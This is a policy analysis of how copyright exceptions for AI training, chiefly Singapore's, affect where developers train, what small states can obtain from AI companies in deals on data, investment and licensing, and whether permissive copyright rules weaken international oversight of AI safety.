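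A 2014 study by Filippov for the Lisbon Council, which Thelle and colleagues cite, found that legal uncertainty led European researchers to abandon data-mining projects or move them to the United States. This finding comes closest to supporting the claim that copyright moves activity, but it concerns academic projects, which need far less computing than a frontier model and are much easier to move.

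Surveys of start-ups point to reasons other than copyright for leaving. About a third of British AI start-ups say they are considering relocation, according to Tech Nation research cited by the UK government. More than a quarter gave better funding or a larger market as the main reason, and more than a tenth gave the regulatory environment, of which copyright is one part. Start-ups considering a move may not make one, and a company can move its headquarters without moving its training.

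In 2024 Meta cancelled the EU release of a frontier Llama model and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Because Meta withheld a finished product from customers, the case is better evidence that rules on selling models can keep some models out of a market than that rules on copying determine where developers train.

The lack of a documented case does not prove that copyright has no influence. Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a site, and their lawyers' advice is confidential. The evidence is weakest on the companies that copyright could affect most, because they may be missing from the record. For example, a start-up that drops a project because it cannot afford to train abroad does not appear in another country's statistics.

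### Data that would settle the question

Better evidence would start with data on where large training runs took place before and after a change in the law. For each run, researchers would need to know where the developer downloaded the works, where it stored them and where the chips were. A developer could scrape pages in Singapore and train in Texas, in which case copyright law might have changed where the copying happened but not where the computing did. Researchers would also need the date when the company chose the site, since companies sign contracts for power and buildings years before the training.

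Singapore's exception took effect a year before ChatGPT set off a worldwide boom in AI training, so an increase in training there after 2021 would be weak evidence that the law had an effect. A researcher could compare Singapore with nearby places whose law did not change, such as Hong Kong and Malaysia. In an invented example, large training runs in Singapore rise from two a year to six, while the average in the other two places rises from two to five. The boom would explain three of the four extra runs, and the law could explain at most one. The estimate would still be too high if Singapore had improved its tax treatment or electricity supply at the same time.

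The same comparison could use training on licensed data as a check. A developer that has licensed all its data faces little copyright risk anywhere, so a change in an exception should not affect where it trains. If licensed and unlicensed runs both moved to Singapore after 2021, something other than copyright probably caused the move. If only the unlicensed runs moved, the evidence that copyright law caused it would be much stronger.

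An American ruling that training is not fair use would be a larger test, because it would raise legal costs for many developers at once without changing the price of chips or power. If companies then moved new training to Japan or Singapore, that would be the evidence that is missing now. If they bought licences and stayed, the threat to leave would look weak even from the developers who can most afford to move.

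## What small states can obtain from AI developers

A text-and-data-mining exception may not bring training runs to a small state, but governments also want investment, better products and payment for their authors. How much of this they can get from a developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving.

### The exit condition

A developer accepts a state's demand only if leaving would cost it more than complying. If it leaves, it loses the profit from that market, and perhaps also data, sites such as offices and data centres, and some of its reputation. Some compliance costs, such as royalties, grow with the number of users, while others, such as the cost of retraining a model without certain works, are the same however small the market is.

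Let N be the number of inhabitants, m the developer's yearly profit per inhabitant, v the yearly compliance cost per inhabitant and F the fixed compliance cost per year. Let A be the yearly value of the data, sites and reputation that the developer would lose. It stays if

N × m + A > N × v + F.

Suppose, with invented figures, that m is $2, v is $0.50, F is $60 million and A is zero.

| | Market of 5 million | Market of 450 million |
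|---|---|---|
| Profit before compliance | $10 million | $900 million |
| Royalties | $2.5 million | $225 million |
| Retraining | $60 million | $60 million |
| Balance | –$52.5 million | +$615 million |
| Developer's choice | Leaves | Complies |

The developer breaks even in a market of 40 million people. A country of five million can still keep the developer by offering it something worth more than $52.5 million a year, or by dropping the demand that creates the fixed cost. If the government asks only for royalties, the developer stays because it pays $2.5 million to keep $10 million.

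Even an affordable demand can fail if other governments might copy it. Suppose the small state asks for $4 million a year while twenty states of the same size watch. If the developer agrees and all twenty then get the same deal, it pays $84 million a year. If it leaves and the others drop the idea, it loses $10 million.

### Why permission is easier than prohibition

A state can permit training without anyone else's agreement. Developers will use the permission if they find it useful, and its legal effect does not depend on the state's size. The government bears little direct cost because the losses fall on copyright owners, many of whom, in Singapore's case, are foreign.

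A small state can easily ban training, but to reach models trained abroad it needs a market-access rule like the one the EU has attempted. Developers will then weigh the cost of complying against the value of the market, and in a state of five million people they will probably delay the product or not release it.

### Canada's dispute with Meta

A threat that fails in Canada, which has about 40 million people, is unlikely to work for a state of five million. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to bargain with news businesses over payment, with compulsory arbitration as a last resort. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, records that Meta announced in August 2023 that it would permanently end news on its Canadian platforms. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return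 for a five-year exemption. In the first year, 459 news businesses shared more than C$96 million.

Meta could afford to pay. Google and Facebook took nearly 75% of the C$18.4 billion that advertisers spent online in Canada in 2024. But Meta could avoid the Act by removing news in Canada while keeping the rest of its business there. Geist, a Canadian law professor, compares the parliamentary budget officer's estimate that Meta would owe at least C$100 million a year with the roughly C$11 million a year in federal advertising that the government withdrew in response. Even if that advertising had been pure profit, Meta saved money as long as news earned it less than about C$89 million a year.

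The value of the regulated activity to the company mattered more than the size of the market. Google may have paid because a search engine is much worse without news. Meta could fill the gap with other content, and Policy Options (2026) reports that short videos and influencer commentary have widely replaced reported news on Meta's platforms. A small state that makes developers pay for news in chatbot answers should likewise expect some of them to switch off news answers there.

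Canada has not formally given way. Meta offered to restore news if Ottawa exempted it from paying (Osman, 2025). *Ottawa won’t change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government said it had "no intention" of changing the Act. Meta has since offered to license Canadian news for its AI products if it gets an exemption and what Canadian Heritage calls "legal clarity" about using news in them. The dispute, which began over links, now includes copyright terms for AI.

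BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a Politico report that Canada and Meta were close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the reported deal. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) objects that Meta would choose which publishers to pay and largely dictate the price. This is a fair description of bargaining without arbitration, though publishers that value free distribution might still prefer such a deal to Meta's blocking of news.

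The United States has also named the Act as a trade irritant. Washington may therefore impose losses on a state that makes demands of an American developer. The exit condition leaves out these losses, which a small, trade-dependent country would find hard to bear.

### Six bargains

Small states also hold assets that raise A, the value of what a developer would lose besides its customers. The following deals show what small states have obtained for these assets. Two are between copyright owners and domestic users, because the owners had something to sell before any foreign developer agreed to buy it.

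| Asset | Parties | Given | Received | Copyright terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional base | Singapore and OpenAI | A partner government and projects in public services, health and finance | A laboratory and a pledge of over S$300 million | Not among the stated aims |
| Language data | Iceland and OpenAI | Over 4 billion words, tests and volunteers' work | Better Icelandic in OpenAI's models | Open licences, free of charge |
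| National archive | Norwegian press owners and the National Library | Newspaper text for training | NOK 45 million a year from the state | Central |
| Collective licensing | Danish owners and institutions that use AI | Use of literary works in internal AI tools | Royalties | Central |
| Energy and capital | Abu Dhabi and OpenAI | Energy and investment partnerships | Wider use of AI in the emirate | Not among the reported subjects |
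| Early adoption | Iceland, Anthropic and Google | Teachers' use and feedback | Tools, training and support | Not among the reported terms |

### Singapore as a regional base

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed its first memorandum with OpenAI on 20 May 2026. The stated aims are to advance applied AI, train people and make AI accessible to citizens, companies and the public sector. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* reports that OpenAI's Singapore laboratory is its first outside the United States and that nobody gave a timeframe for the $300m. Without one, the pledge is hard to enforce or to compare with other investments.

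In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) praises Singapore for making AI central to its plans for growth, public services and education. Those plans are a reason to expect customers and staff there, and an applied laboratory mostly puts existing models to use, which requires much less copying than training a new one. Singapore's legal system may still have helped attract the company. MinLaw and IPOS list regulatory stability and business certainty among the defining features of Singapore's copyright regime, and a company choosing a regional headquarters is likely to value both. This advantage comes from decades of predictable courts and ministries, so another government cannot acquire it by copying section 244.

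Singapore also avoids depending on one partner. Its Economic Development Board announced a National AI Partnership with Google alongside the OpenAI memorandum, so if one company reduces its commitment, the government can turn to the other.

### Iceland's language data

Because fewer than 400,000 people speak Icelandic, hardly any developer would pay to improve a model for them, so the government paid instead. *The Icelandic Approach* (Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, 2024) describes a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 and produced text collections, voice recordings and software under open licences. In May 2022 the president led a delegation to American technology companies to offer them these resources, and the most successful meeting led to Iceland's work with OpenAI.

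OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how the language technology company Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to correct GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 produced four answers to each question, and a volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal one, which OpenAI used in further training. An earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 examples had disappointed the team, but this method could produce results with 100. Iceland later supplied its text collection, and the ministry reports that OpenAI used it in GPT-4 Turbo and every model after that.

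The arrangement included copyright terms, but these were concessions by Icelanders. Authors feared lost sales and imitations of their style. The programme agreed with the Writers' Union to break contributed books into fragments of about 500 words, put them in random order and leave out authors' names by default. This makes it hard to reconstruct a novel, a protection that Singapore's exception does not give authors.

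Iceland did not ask for money or exclusivity. Since the licences are open, every developer can use the same data. That was sensible for Iceland's purpose, because Icelanders benefit when as many products as possible work in their language. But although the data can attract developers, Iceland cannot threaten to withdraw it from a company that behaves badly. The Welsh Government has made a similar choice. Arsyllfa reports that the government will give OpenAI training data to improve ChatGPT's Welsh, and that the partnership will establish open data archives.

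### Norway's newspaper archive

On 19 December 2025, Norway's National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the state pays NOK 45 million a year, about eight kroner per inhabitant, to train Norwegian language models on newspaper text. According to a summary by Kopinor, the text must be more than a year old, so readers still have a reason to buy current news.

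Publishers can withhold their works from future training, and every three months the library must remove listed articles from its collection. The library may not pass the collection to third parties. A foreign developer that wants the data must first reach an agreement with the owners, and the library will then help deliver it. The owners can therefore offer data that a company cannot get by scraping, at least for material that exists only in the archive.

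The Norwegians also tested whether the works they were buying improved their models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares how models trained with and without protected works perform on Norwegian tasks. Books and newspapers improved the results, while fiction possibly made them worse. If the finding about fiction holds, publishers of news and non-fiction have more bargaining power than novelists, whose work a developer might do without.

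The library may give the finished models away, including for commercial use. According to the National Library of Norway (2026), its licence forbids users from deliberately recreating training material or offering services that mainly replace the newspapers. A developer could still learn something about Norwegian from a free model without buying the archive. Models already released remain available if the parties end the contract, so the owners lose their bargaining power over those models at release.

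The contract also does not cover any earlier training of the base models the library builds on. If the library started from a foreign model whose developer had copied Norwegian books without permission, Kopinor's licence would cover only the training the library added. Norway has therefore obtained payment from its own taxpayers for one use of its press, but has not shown that it can make a foreign developer pay.

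### Collective licensing in the Nordic countries

The copyright owner of one book has no leverage over a large developer, but a society that represents a whole country's authors can refuse permission for all their works at once. Nordic law also provides for extended collective licensing, which covers non-members unless they opt out.

Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, describes how Denmark introduced extended collective licensing for AI. Leading organisations of composers and publishers advised members to opt out of Denmark's version of the EU exception for commercial mining, and many owners did. On 8 December 2025 the culture ministry approved the first extended licence for AI, run by the society Tekst & Node. Owners who have opted out of the exception receive a share of the licence fees without doing anything further, while those who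 have not opted out get no payment from those who mine their work.

The licence covers internal uses, such as teaching in primary schools and companies' own AI tools. It does not permit training models for public use, so it provides no evidence yet of what a foreign developer would pay. Schools and offices are easier to license to because they cannot move abroad.

Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025) reports that music societies in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden adopted joint principles for licensing generative AI in June 2025. These countries have about 28 million inhabitants in total. In the invented example, a joint market of that size would earn the developer $42 million after royalties, against a fixed cost of $60 million. Cooperation would cut the developer's shortfall from $52.5 million to $18 million, and the countries' data or sites might cover the rest. However,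 the societies have agreed only on principles, and no Nordic government has promised to exclude developers that refuse to pay.

Kopiosto, the Finnish society for text and images, and its Nordic counterparts demand that developers disclose their training material. They argue that developers who don't must be presumed to have used protected works without permission. This would relieve owners of the burden of proving such use, which defeated some of the claims in court, but only a legislature or a court can make the presumption a rule. An expert group whose report the Danish Ministry of Culture published wants Denmark to propose replacing the EU's opt-out with a requirement of explicit consent, a change Denmark cannot make alone.

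### Energy, capital and early adoption

Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies. Regional funds are also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of US$20–30 billion. The United Arab Emirates has slightly more than ten million people, too few for any plausible profit from its users to be worth that much to a developer. The chance to raise such sums can therefore outweigh a large compliance cost. It is unclear whether Abu Dhabi has used this leverage to change how OpenAI behaves, but the reported subjects of the agreements suggest that it wanted returns and services.

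A state that supplies energy to a data centre keeps some power over it for as long as the site needs electricity, while an investor state's position weakens once it has paid, unless it has bought voting or contractual rights. Either can bargain over copyright, but a government with money to invest has little obvious reason to use its influence to secure fees for authors.

Early adoption costs a state much less. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a national education pilot in Iceland, which Euronews (2025) reported would give hundreds of teachers access to its model Claude. The teachers' union federation ETUCE's *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education* describes a limited trial rather than a nationwide change. The pilot lasted six months and involved about 7% of primary and secondary teachers, with some 260 using Claude and about 300 using Google's Gemini. Teachers took part voluntarily, and the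 authorities wanted to evaluate the tools before deciding whether to use them further.

Iceland gave little beyond its teachers' time and the use of its name, which had some value. Anthropic cited the Icelandic pilot as one of the world's first comprehensive national ones when it announced an education partnership with Rwanda. A small country is useful for this purpose because a national programme there needs only a few hundred teachers. The advantage fades as more countries sign up, and it gives the state more influence before its partnership is announced than afterwards. By testing two suppliers, Iceland at least kept it easy to leave either one.

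### The refusal by Singapore's writers

Singapore's exception did not give its government all the material it wanted for its own language model. In December 2023 the government launched a US$52 million programme to train the model on local and regional sources. Asia IP's *Singaporean writers reject use of their works to train LLM* (2024) reports that officials emailed local writers in March 2024 asking permission to use their works, and that the writers firmly refused.

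Officials sent the literary community a survey that recognised "the delicate nature of this topic", according to Singapore Unbound's *IMDA Must Uphold Authors’ and Publishers’ Intellectual Property Rights*. Some recipients thought the officials should have started with a wider discussion. The Straits Times' *Singaporean writers object to IMDA using their works* reports a call for IMDA to consult writers, translators, editors and publishers before going further. In Parliament, Usha Chandradas asked whether contributors would be paid. The Ministry of Communications and Information's reply, *MCI's response to PQ on Remuneration for National Multimodel Large Language Model* (2024), describes the programme as a research effort to build models that better understand Singapore's many languages and cultures.

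The government probably did not need permission for any book it could lawfully obtain and copy. It asked anyway, perhaps partly because a national model trained against the wishes of the nation's writers would be an embarrassment. The writers' refusal therefore mattered to a ministry that has to keep dealing with them. A foreign company without that concern could buy the books, scan them in Singapore and rely on the exception. *AI Training and Copyright Infringement* (Hays, 2024) quotes one author as saying of policies that allow such training, "There is very little we can do."

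### Trading an exception that everyone already has

Section 244 applies to anyone who meets its conditions, including a company that has invested nothing in Singapore. The government cannot offer it to OpenAI in return for a laboratory, because OpenAI can already use it. Threatening to repeal it would also be awkward, because repeal would take an act of Parliament, hurt local companies as well as foreign ones, and not affect copies that developers had already made.

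In the Nordic countries the same problem has become a legal dispute over what collecting societies may sell. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, notes that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers, and therefore asks whether societies that extend their licences to such uses are meeting their duties under EU law. If they are not, a government that grants a broad exception takes away part of what its own copyright owners could have sold. Danish owners can still sell licences because they reserved their rights first, an option Singapore's owners do not have.

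A state can still bargain over uses that its exception does not cover. Singapore refused to let developers break digital locks, and the government's review, quoted by CEPA, cites a leading publisher that licenses works behind secure access for AI training. Governments can also make a new exception conditional on payment or local investment, as Australian ministers have considered. But a conditional permission is less useful to developers, because they cannot be certain of keeping it if their investment disappoints the government. Singapore gave up the power to bargain with individual companies so that all of them could rely on its exception.

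### Hard to replace, or nothing left to offer

*The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argues that small states gain bargaining power by becoming hard to replace in the AI supply chain. Pong points to Singapore's more than 70 data centres and over 25 subsea cables, Google's commitment of over US$850 million, and a further S$12 billion that Amazon's cloud business is investing by 2028. By this reasoning, a permissive law is worth its drawbacks if it helps attract businesses that would then find it expensive to leave.

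Hays is more sceptical in the CEPA article, finding that Singapore's and Japan's experience shows the limits of AI-friendly copyright law. Both governments gave developers a free alternative to licensing but, under pressure from copyright owners, now encourage licensing deals. Hays adds that owners in some small or developing countries lack the political and economic weight to attract global AI companies' attention.

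Pong's argument is persuasive for cables and data centres, which take years and billions to duplicate, but much weaker for the exception, which any legislature can copy, as Malaysia may soon do. Infrastructure also creates dependence on both sides. Pong quotes a regional developer who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" A ministry that has built its services on one company's models will hesitate to threaten that company.

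Sceptics can overstate what Singapore gave up. If Singapore had kept authors' right to refuse, developers could still have trained on Singaporean books abroad, so the right would have earned local authors little. Hays also reports that copyright industries contribute about 5% of Singapore's GDP, against more than 17% for the digital economy. Singapore therefore gave up little by adopting the exception, and because developers could train elsewhere, it was never likely to get much in return.

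## Whether permissive copyright rules weaken coordinated oversight

Singapore's exception may have won it little from developers and still make other countries' rules harder to maintain. Coordinated oversight means rules or supervision of AI that several governments apply together or align on purpose. The argument that permissive copyright law weakens it has five steps:

1. Developers can move training to another country.
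2. Copyright costs them enough to make the move worthwhile.
3. Strict countries cannot apply their rules to models trained elsewhere.
4. Strict countries therefore loosen their own copyright rules.
5. Laxity in copyright then spreads to the oversight of AI safety.

The steps are partly independent. A government may loosen its law because it fears that developers will leave, even if none would have.

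### Three theories of regulatory competition

In a race to the bottom, governments compete for mobile businesses by lowering standards that all of them would rather keep. Suppose, using invented figures, two countries each value their AI training at 4 and their authors' licence income at 3. If one country allows training without licence fees, all training moves there and authors in both countries lose their licence income.

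| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A loosens** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each country does better by loosening, whatever the other does, so both loosen and get 4 instead of the 7 each would get if neither did. This result depends on enough training moving. If only a share s of B's training moves, A gets 4 + 4s by loosening first, which is more than 7 only when s is above three quarters.

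The "Brussels effect" works in the opposite direction. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* credits the theory to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who proposed it to explain why businesses often comply with EU requirements outside Europe. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and meeting them everywhere may be cheaper than running two versions of a product. The theory works best for rules on things that companies cannot move out of Europe. They can move training but not their European customers, which is why recital 106 of the AI Act attaches copyright duties to the sale of a model.

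The third theory is the "race to the middle", in which competition pushes countries towards moderate rules. In *JIPEL Volume 14 Number 1* (2024), Zheng makes this case for patents, comparing how the United States, Europe and China set rules for patents that technical standards require. Drawing on the history of maritime law, Zheng argues that competition between jurisdictions can balance the interests of inventors and the companies that use their inventions. Sag and Yu apply the phrase to copyright.

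### Developers can move training

This is the best supported of the five claims. British officials reported that companies based in Britain develop frontier models but train them abroad. In Australia, the law firm Ashurst tells businesses that training offshore "remains most attractive", at least for the three years that the Productivity Commission wants the government to monitor the licensing market.

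Renting chips abroad is not enough if the company downloads the works at home, so it must also collect its data abroad. Ashurst also warns that a company training overseas is subject to local law, and that the scope of both American fair use and the EU exception remains unsettled. These obstacles make moving more expensive but not impossible.

### Copyright costs enough to move it

American advocates of fair use give the most alarming estimates of the harm copyright could do to AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI*, a ruling that training is not fair use could have "a massive chilling effect on AI development and investment". Hwang and Levine (2025) call copyright the greatest hurdle for the United States in its AI race with China. The legal risk is growing. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*,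 counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

Copyright owners reply that developers can buy licences, and point to deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sag argues that these deals are weaker evidence than they seem. In several, developers are paying mainly for reliable data feeds or for the right to use articles in a chatbot's answers, and Reddit sold access to posts whose copyright belongs to its users. If Sag is right, the price of licensing everything a model learns from is unknown and could be far higher than the deals suggest.

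High copyright costs at home give a developer a reason to move only if moving avoids them. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, the largest known bill of this kind, but Singapore's exception does not cover developers that knowingly copy from pirate libraries either. Copyright probably does lead some small firms to drop projects they cannot license, although the Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* denies that it is a barrier to AI at all. But even Onward, which calls British copyright law perhaps the "gravest present danger" to the country's AI sector, also lists restrictive planning rules and the highest industrial electricity costs among developed countries as problems.

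The studies of AI activity found no clear case of a developer moving training because of copyright, and most frontier training stays in the United States despite the lawsuits there. On present evidence, copyright is one of several factors in where developers train, and seldom the deciding one. A final U.S. ruling against fair use could change that quickly.

### Strict markets cannot reach foreign training

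The best argument that permissive copyright rules weaken coordinated oversight is that copyright law is territorial. Getty could not pursue its training claim in London, and Quintais argues that recital 106 of the EU AI Act cannot extend EU copyright duties to copies made abroad.

Countries with strict copyright rules can still act against the finished model. The Munich court held Suno liable for songs its model had memorised on German servers and for similar songs it generated for German users. The EU can also keep a model off its market. In addition, several leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, have signed a code that requires their crawlers to obey robots.txt files, with no geographical limit. A signatory that uses one crawler worldwide will therefore respect opt-outs even when it copies in Singapore, where the law does not require it to. This would be a Brussels effect in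 the strict sense, because it would result from the cost of running two systems.

It is unclear how common this is. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. According to the analysis, the effect is "not yet broad-based" and is concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to align. Citing a law is also much easier than changing a training run. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services.

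Splitting a model in this way is harder than splitting a website, because a second model needs a second training run. The expense encourages companies to train a single compliant model for every market. It also gives a company that has already trained on reserved works a reason to withhold its model from Europe, much as Meta withheld a Llama model in 2024 over broader regulatory concerns.

Governments have been slower than companies to follow the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the country whose AI laws most clearly resemble the EU's, and finds similar draft frameworks only in Canada and Brazil. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* warns against conflating EU law that applies abroad by its own terms with foreign companies or parliaments choosing to copy it. For models trained in Singapore, the EU relies on voluntary compliance and on applying its own law abroad, the legal basis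 for which is disputed. Strict markets therefore cannot reach the copying of works during training abroad, but they can largely regulate the sale of the resulting models.

### Other states loosen their rules

The evidence that permissive copyright rules weaken coordinated oversight is political. British ministers twice proposed wider exceptions because developers trained elsewhere, Australian ministers reopened a question they had closed, and Hong Kong and Malaysia proposed exceptions after other places had adopted them. The same pattern now appears in the United States, where the Foundation for American Innovation warns that American allies, including Japan and Israel, hope to make up for their lack of leading companies with friendlier mining rules. Yet Israel's government lawyers had relied heavily on American fair use decisions when they wrote their opinion. Advocates in each country can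 therefore cite the other's permissive rules to argue for their own.

The EU has also adjusted its requirements under pressure to keep up. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, judged that small changes to the copyright requirements in the Code of Practice would sustain AI growth "for now" but create new challenges.

So far, however, none of the four governments that considered a new exception has enacted one. *Copyright exceptions fall short in the AI age* (Akritidou, 2026), written for the picture agencies' association CEPIC, describes one country after another dropping the idea in favour of licensing. That account fits Britain, but Australia's ministers resumed work on a form of conditional permission within months.

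Governments also have reasons to loosen copyright besides keeping up with rivals. Biga argues that restrictive rules make it risky or impossible to digitise local archives, so a country may lack models that work well with its language and culture. A government that acts for this reason would want an exception even if every other country had strict rules.

#### Sag and Yu's evidence for convergence

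Sag and Yu base their convergence thesis on a survey that includes the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Israel, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates. They compare whether each place allows commercial use, requires lawful access or lets owners opt out. They argue that the laws differ in form but are similar in substance, because all make some room for computational uses that do not communicate an author's expression.

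PPC Land's *Global copyright laws converge to support AI training, new study reveals* describes a study with three explanations for the convergence. First, copyright everywhere protects expression but not ideas, which gives lawyers in very different systems a common reason to excuse analysis. Second, countries compete in AI. Third, governments that reform their copyright law tend to choose a position between the extremes. China fits the pattern only loosely because, according to the article, it has no specific exception for AI training, though it has amended its law in a way that would let regulators create one.

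Sag and Yu published in 2025, so the refusals that followed are a fair test of their thesis. Britain easily fits it, because its exception for non-commercial research already allows unlicensed mining in some circumstances. But since Singapore and Britain both count as examples, the thesis is of very little use to a commercial developer. Australia is a counterexample because it has no general exception for mining, and there are others. *India's moment to restore balance to copyright* describes a study that found flexible fair use in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, a narrow exception for incidental storage in India, and no exception in any other country surveyed. Mazzi and Di Lazzaro report that Brazil, Ukraine and Canada are considering new kinds of rights, and they see national approaches diverging.

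Countries that share a rule do not always apply it the same way. Slovenia has adopted the EU's exceptions, but its law does not expressly recognise freely available web pages as lawfully accessed, which may leave its developers worse off than those elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* finds "substantial divergence" in national law and asks whether a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is only a matter of time. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, binds 166 members and limits the exceptions they may adopt. A strict country could therefore challenge a permissive one at the WTO, though the case would take years and retaliation over a copyright exception would be expensive.

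Recent changes show better signs of movement towards a middle position. Japan's expert committee narrowed the common reading of its exception in 2024, and Singapore declined to let developers break digital locks. Among the stricter countries, Australian ministers are considering letting developers use works in return for payment. This would be a different middle position from the EU's, where developers pay nothing for works whose owners have not opted out. A race to the bottom would produce neither, because both give owners something that Singapore's law does not. The evidence fits a partial and uneven convergence, in which competition pulls some strict countries towards permission and organised owners make them attach conditions.

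### Laxity spreads to safety

A copyright exception excuses only copying. Singapore's section 244 gives a developer a defence to an infringement claim, but it does not waive any duty to test a model, report an accident or protect its weights from theft. Advocate General Szpunar makes a related point about the implications of AI in the *Like Company* opinion, writing that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction of those implications".

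Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a copyright policy, while Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A company that trained such a model lawfully in Singapore must meet all of these requirements when it sells the model in the EU.

Safety duties of this kind also avoid the territorial objection to recital 106. A regulator can test a finished model in the same way whether its developer trained it in Singapore or in Munich, and the test does not depend on any territorial right. Location matters more for dangers that arise before any sale, such as the theft of a model during training or its use inside the company that built it. A state that hosted large training runs and ignored those dangers could weaken everyone's oversight, whether or not its copyright law was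 permissive.

Singapore has taken part in international cooperation on AI safety rather than avoiding it. In May 2024 it designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models. In November 2024 it became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, alongside Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Under the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), members work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

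Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint tests. The participants tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They looked for five kinds of failure, including intellectual property infringement, and found that the models' safety behaviour could vary between languages. Disagreement over copyright did not stop Australia, where training generally needs a licence, from working on this test with Japan and Singapore, where it generally does not.

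In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, who wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The document divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and identifies topics on which rival companies and countries have a common interest in sharing results. American and Chinese researchers both took part. Singapore was well placed to host them because it is a small state that neither government regards as a competitor.

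These activities place almost no burden on developers. The Consensus is a research agenda, the network has no power over companies, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) is voluntary. They are good evidence that a state can be permissive on copyright and still contribute to safety research, but weak evidence of how Singapore would respond to a binding international rule that its largest investors opposed. Israel went a little further, at least on paper, when it became one of the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The convention binds states that ratify it but leaves them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies.

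#### Competing for developers by avoiding every burden

A government that wants to attract developers might avoid imposing any kind of burden on them. Permissive copyright rules and weak oversight would then both result from its dependence on those companies. Singapore gives some grounds for this worry. Its agencies want technical safeguards for copyright owners to stay non-binding because technology changes faster than legislation, and the same reasoning could justify keeping safety rules voluntary indefinitely.

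Britain does not fit the claim that permissive copyright weakens AI oversight, which implies that countries refusing a broad exception should be stricter on safety. It has kept its narrow research exception, hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and created the first national AI safety institute, yet by the end of 2025 it had passed no general law on frontier models. Its ministers declined to apply copyright conditions to imported models for fear of losing them, and a costly safety rule would meet the same objection. A government that wants to keep access to developers' products can hold back from regulating them, whatever its copyright exception allows.

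Whether the worry comes true depends on how much safety rules burden developers. Bruegel considers the transparency and safety chapters of the EU's Code easy to comply with, unlike the one on copyright. TechTarget notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. One company is slim evidence, but this shows that a developer can resist copyright commitments and accept safety ones. While safety rules are this easy to follow, a small state gains little by waiving them. But if a rule could delay a release for six months, a government competing for developers might find an exemption worth offering. Singapore does legislate when it sees a direct threat at home, as it did in 2024 when Parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns.

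### What the global minimum tax suggests

Governments faced a similar problem with corporate tax. For decades, low-tax states attracted profits that companies had earned largely elsewhere, and other countries cut their own rates partly in response. In 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules* (2021) set out how the minimum tax works.

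Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a state that taxes it at 5%. That state collects €5 million, and Germany may collect the other €10 million needed to reach a 15% minimum, leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings. If the parent company's country does not collect the difference, other countries where the group operates may do so. The low-tax state no longer attracts the group by charging 5%, because the group pays €15 million either way. The state can instead raise its rate to 15% and keep the whole amount. Singapore introduced a top-up tax of this kind for large groups from January 2025, even though low taxes had long been part of its appeal to investors.

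In the arbitrage condition, the minimum tax brings r close to 1, so the company bears the strict countries' cost wherever it goes. The tax doesn't require the permissive state's agreement, and it gives that state a financial reason to match the others.

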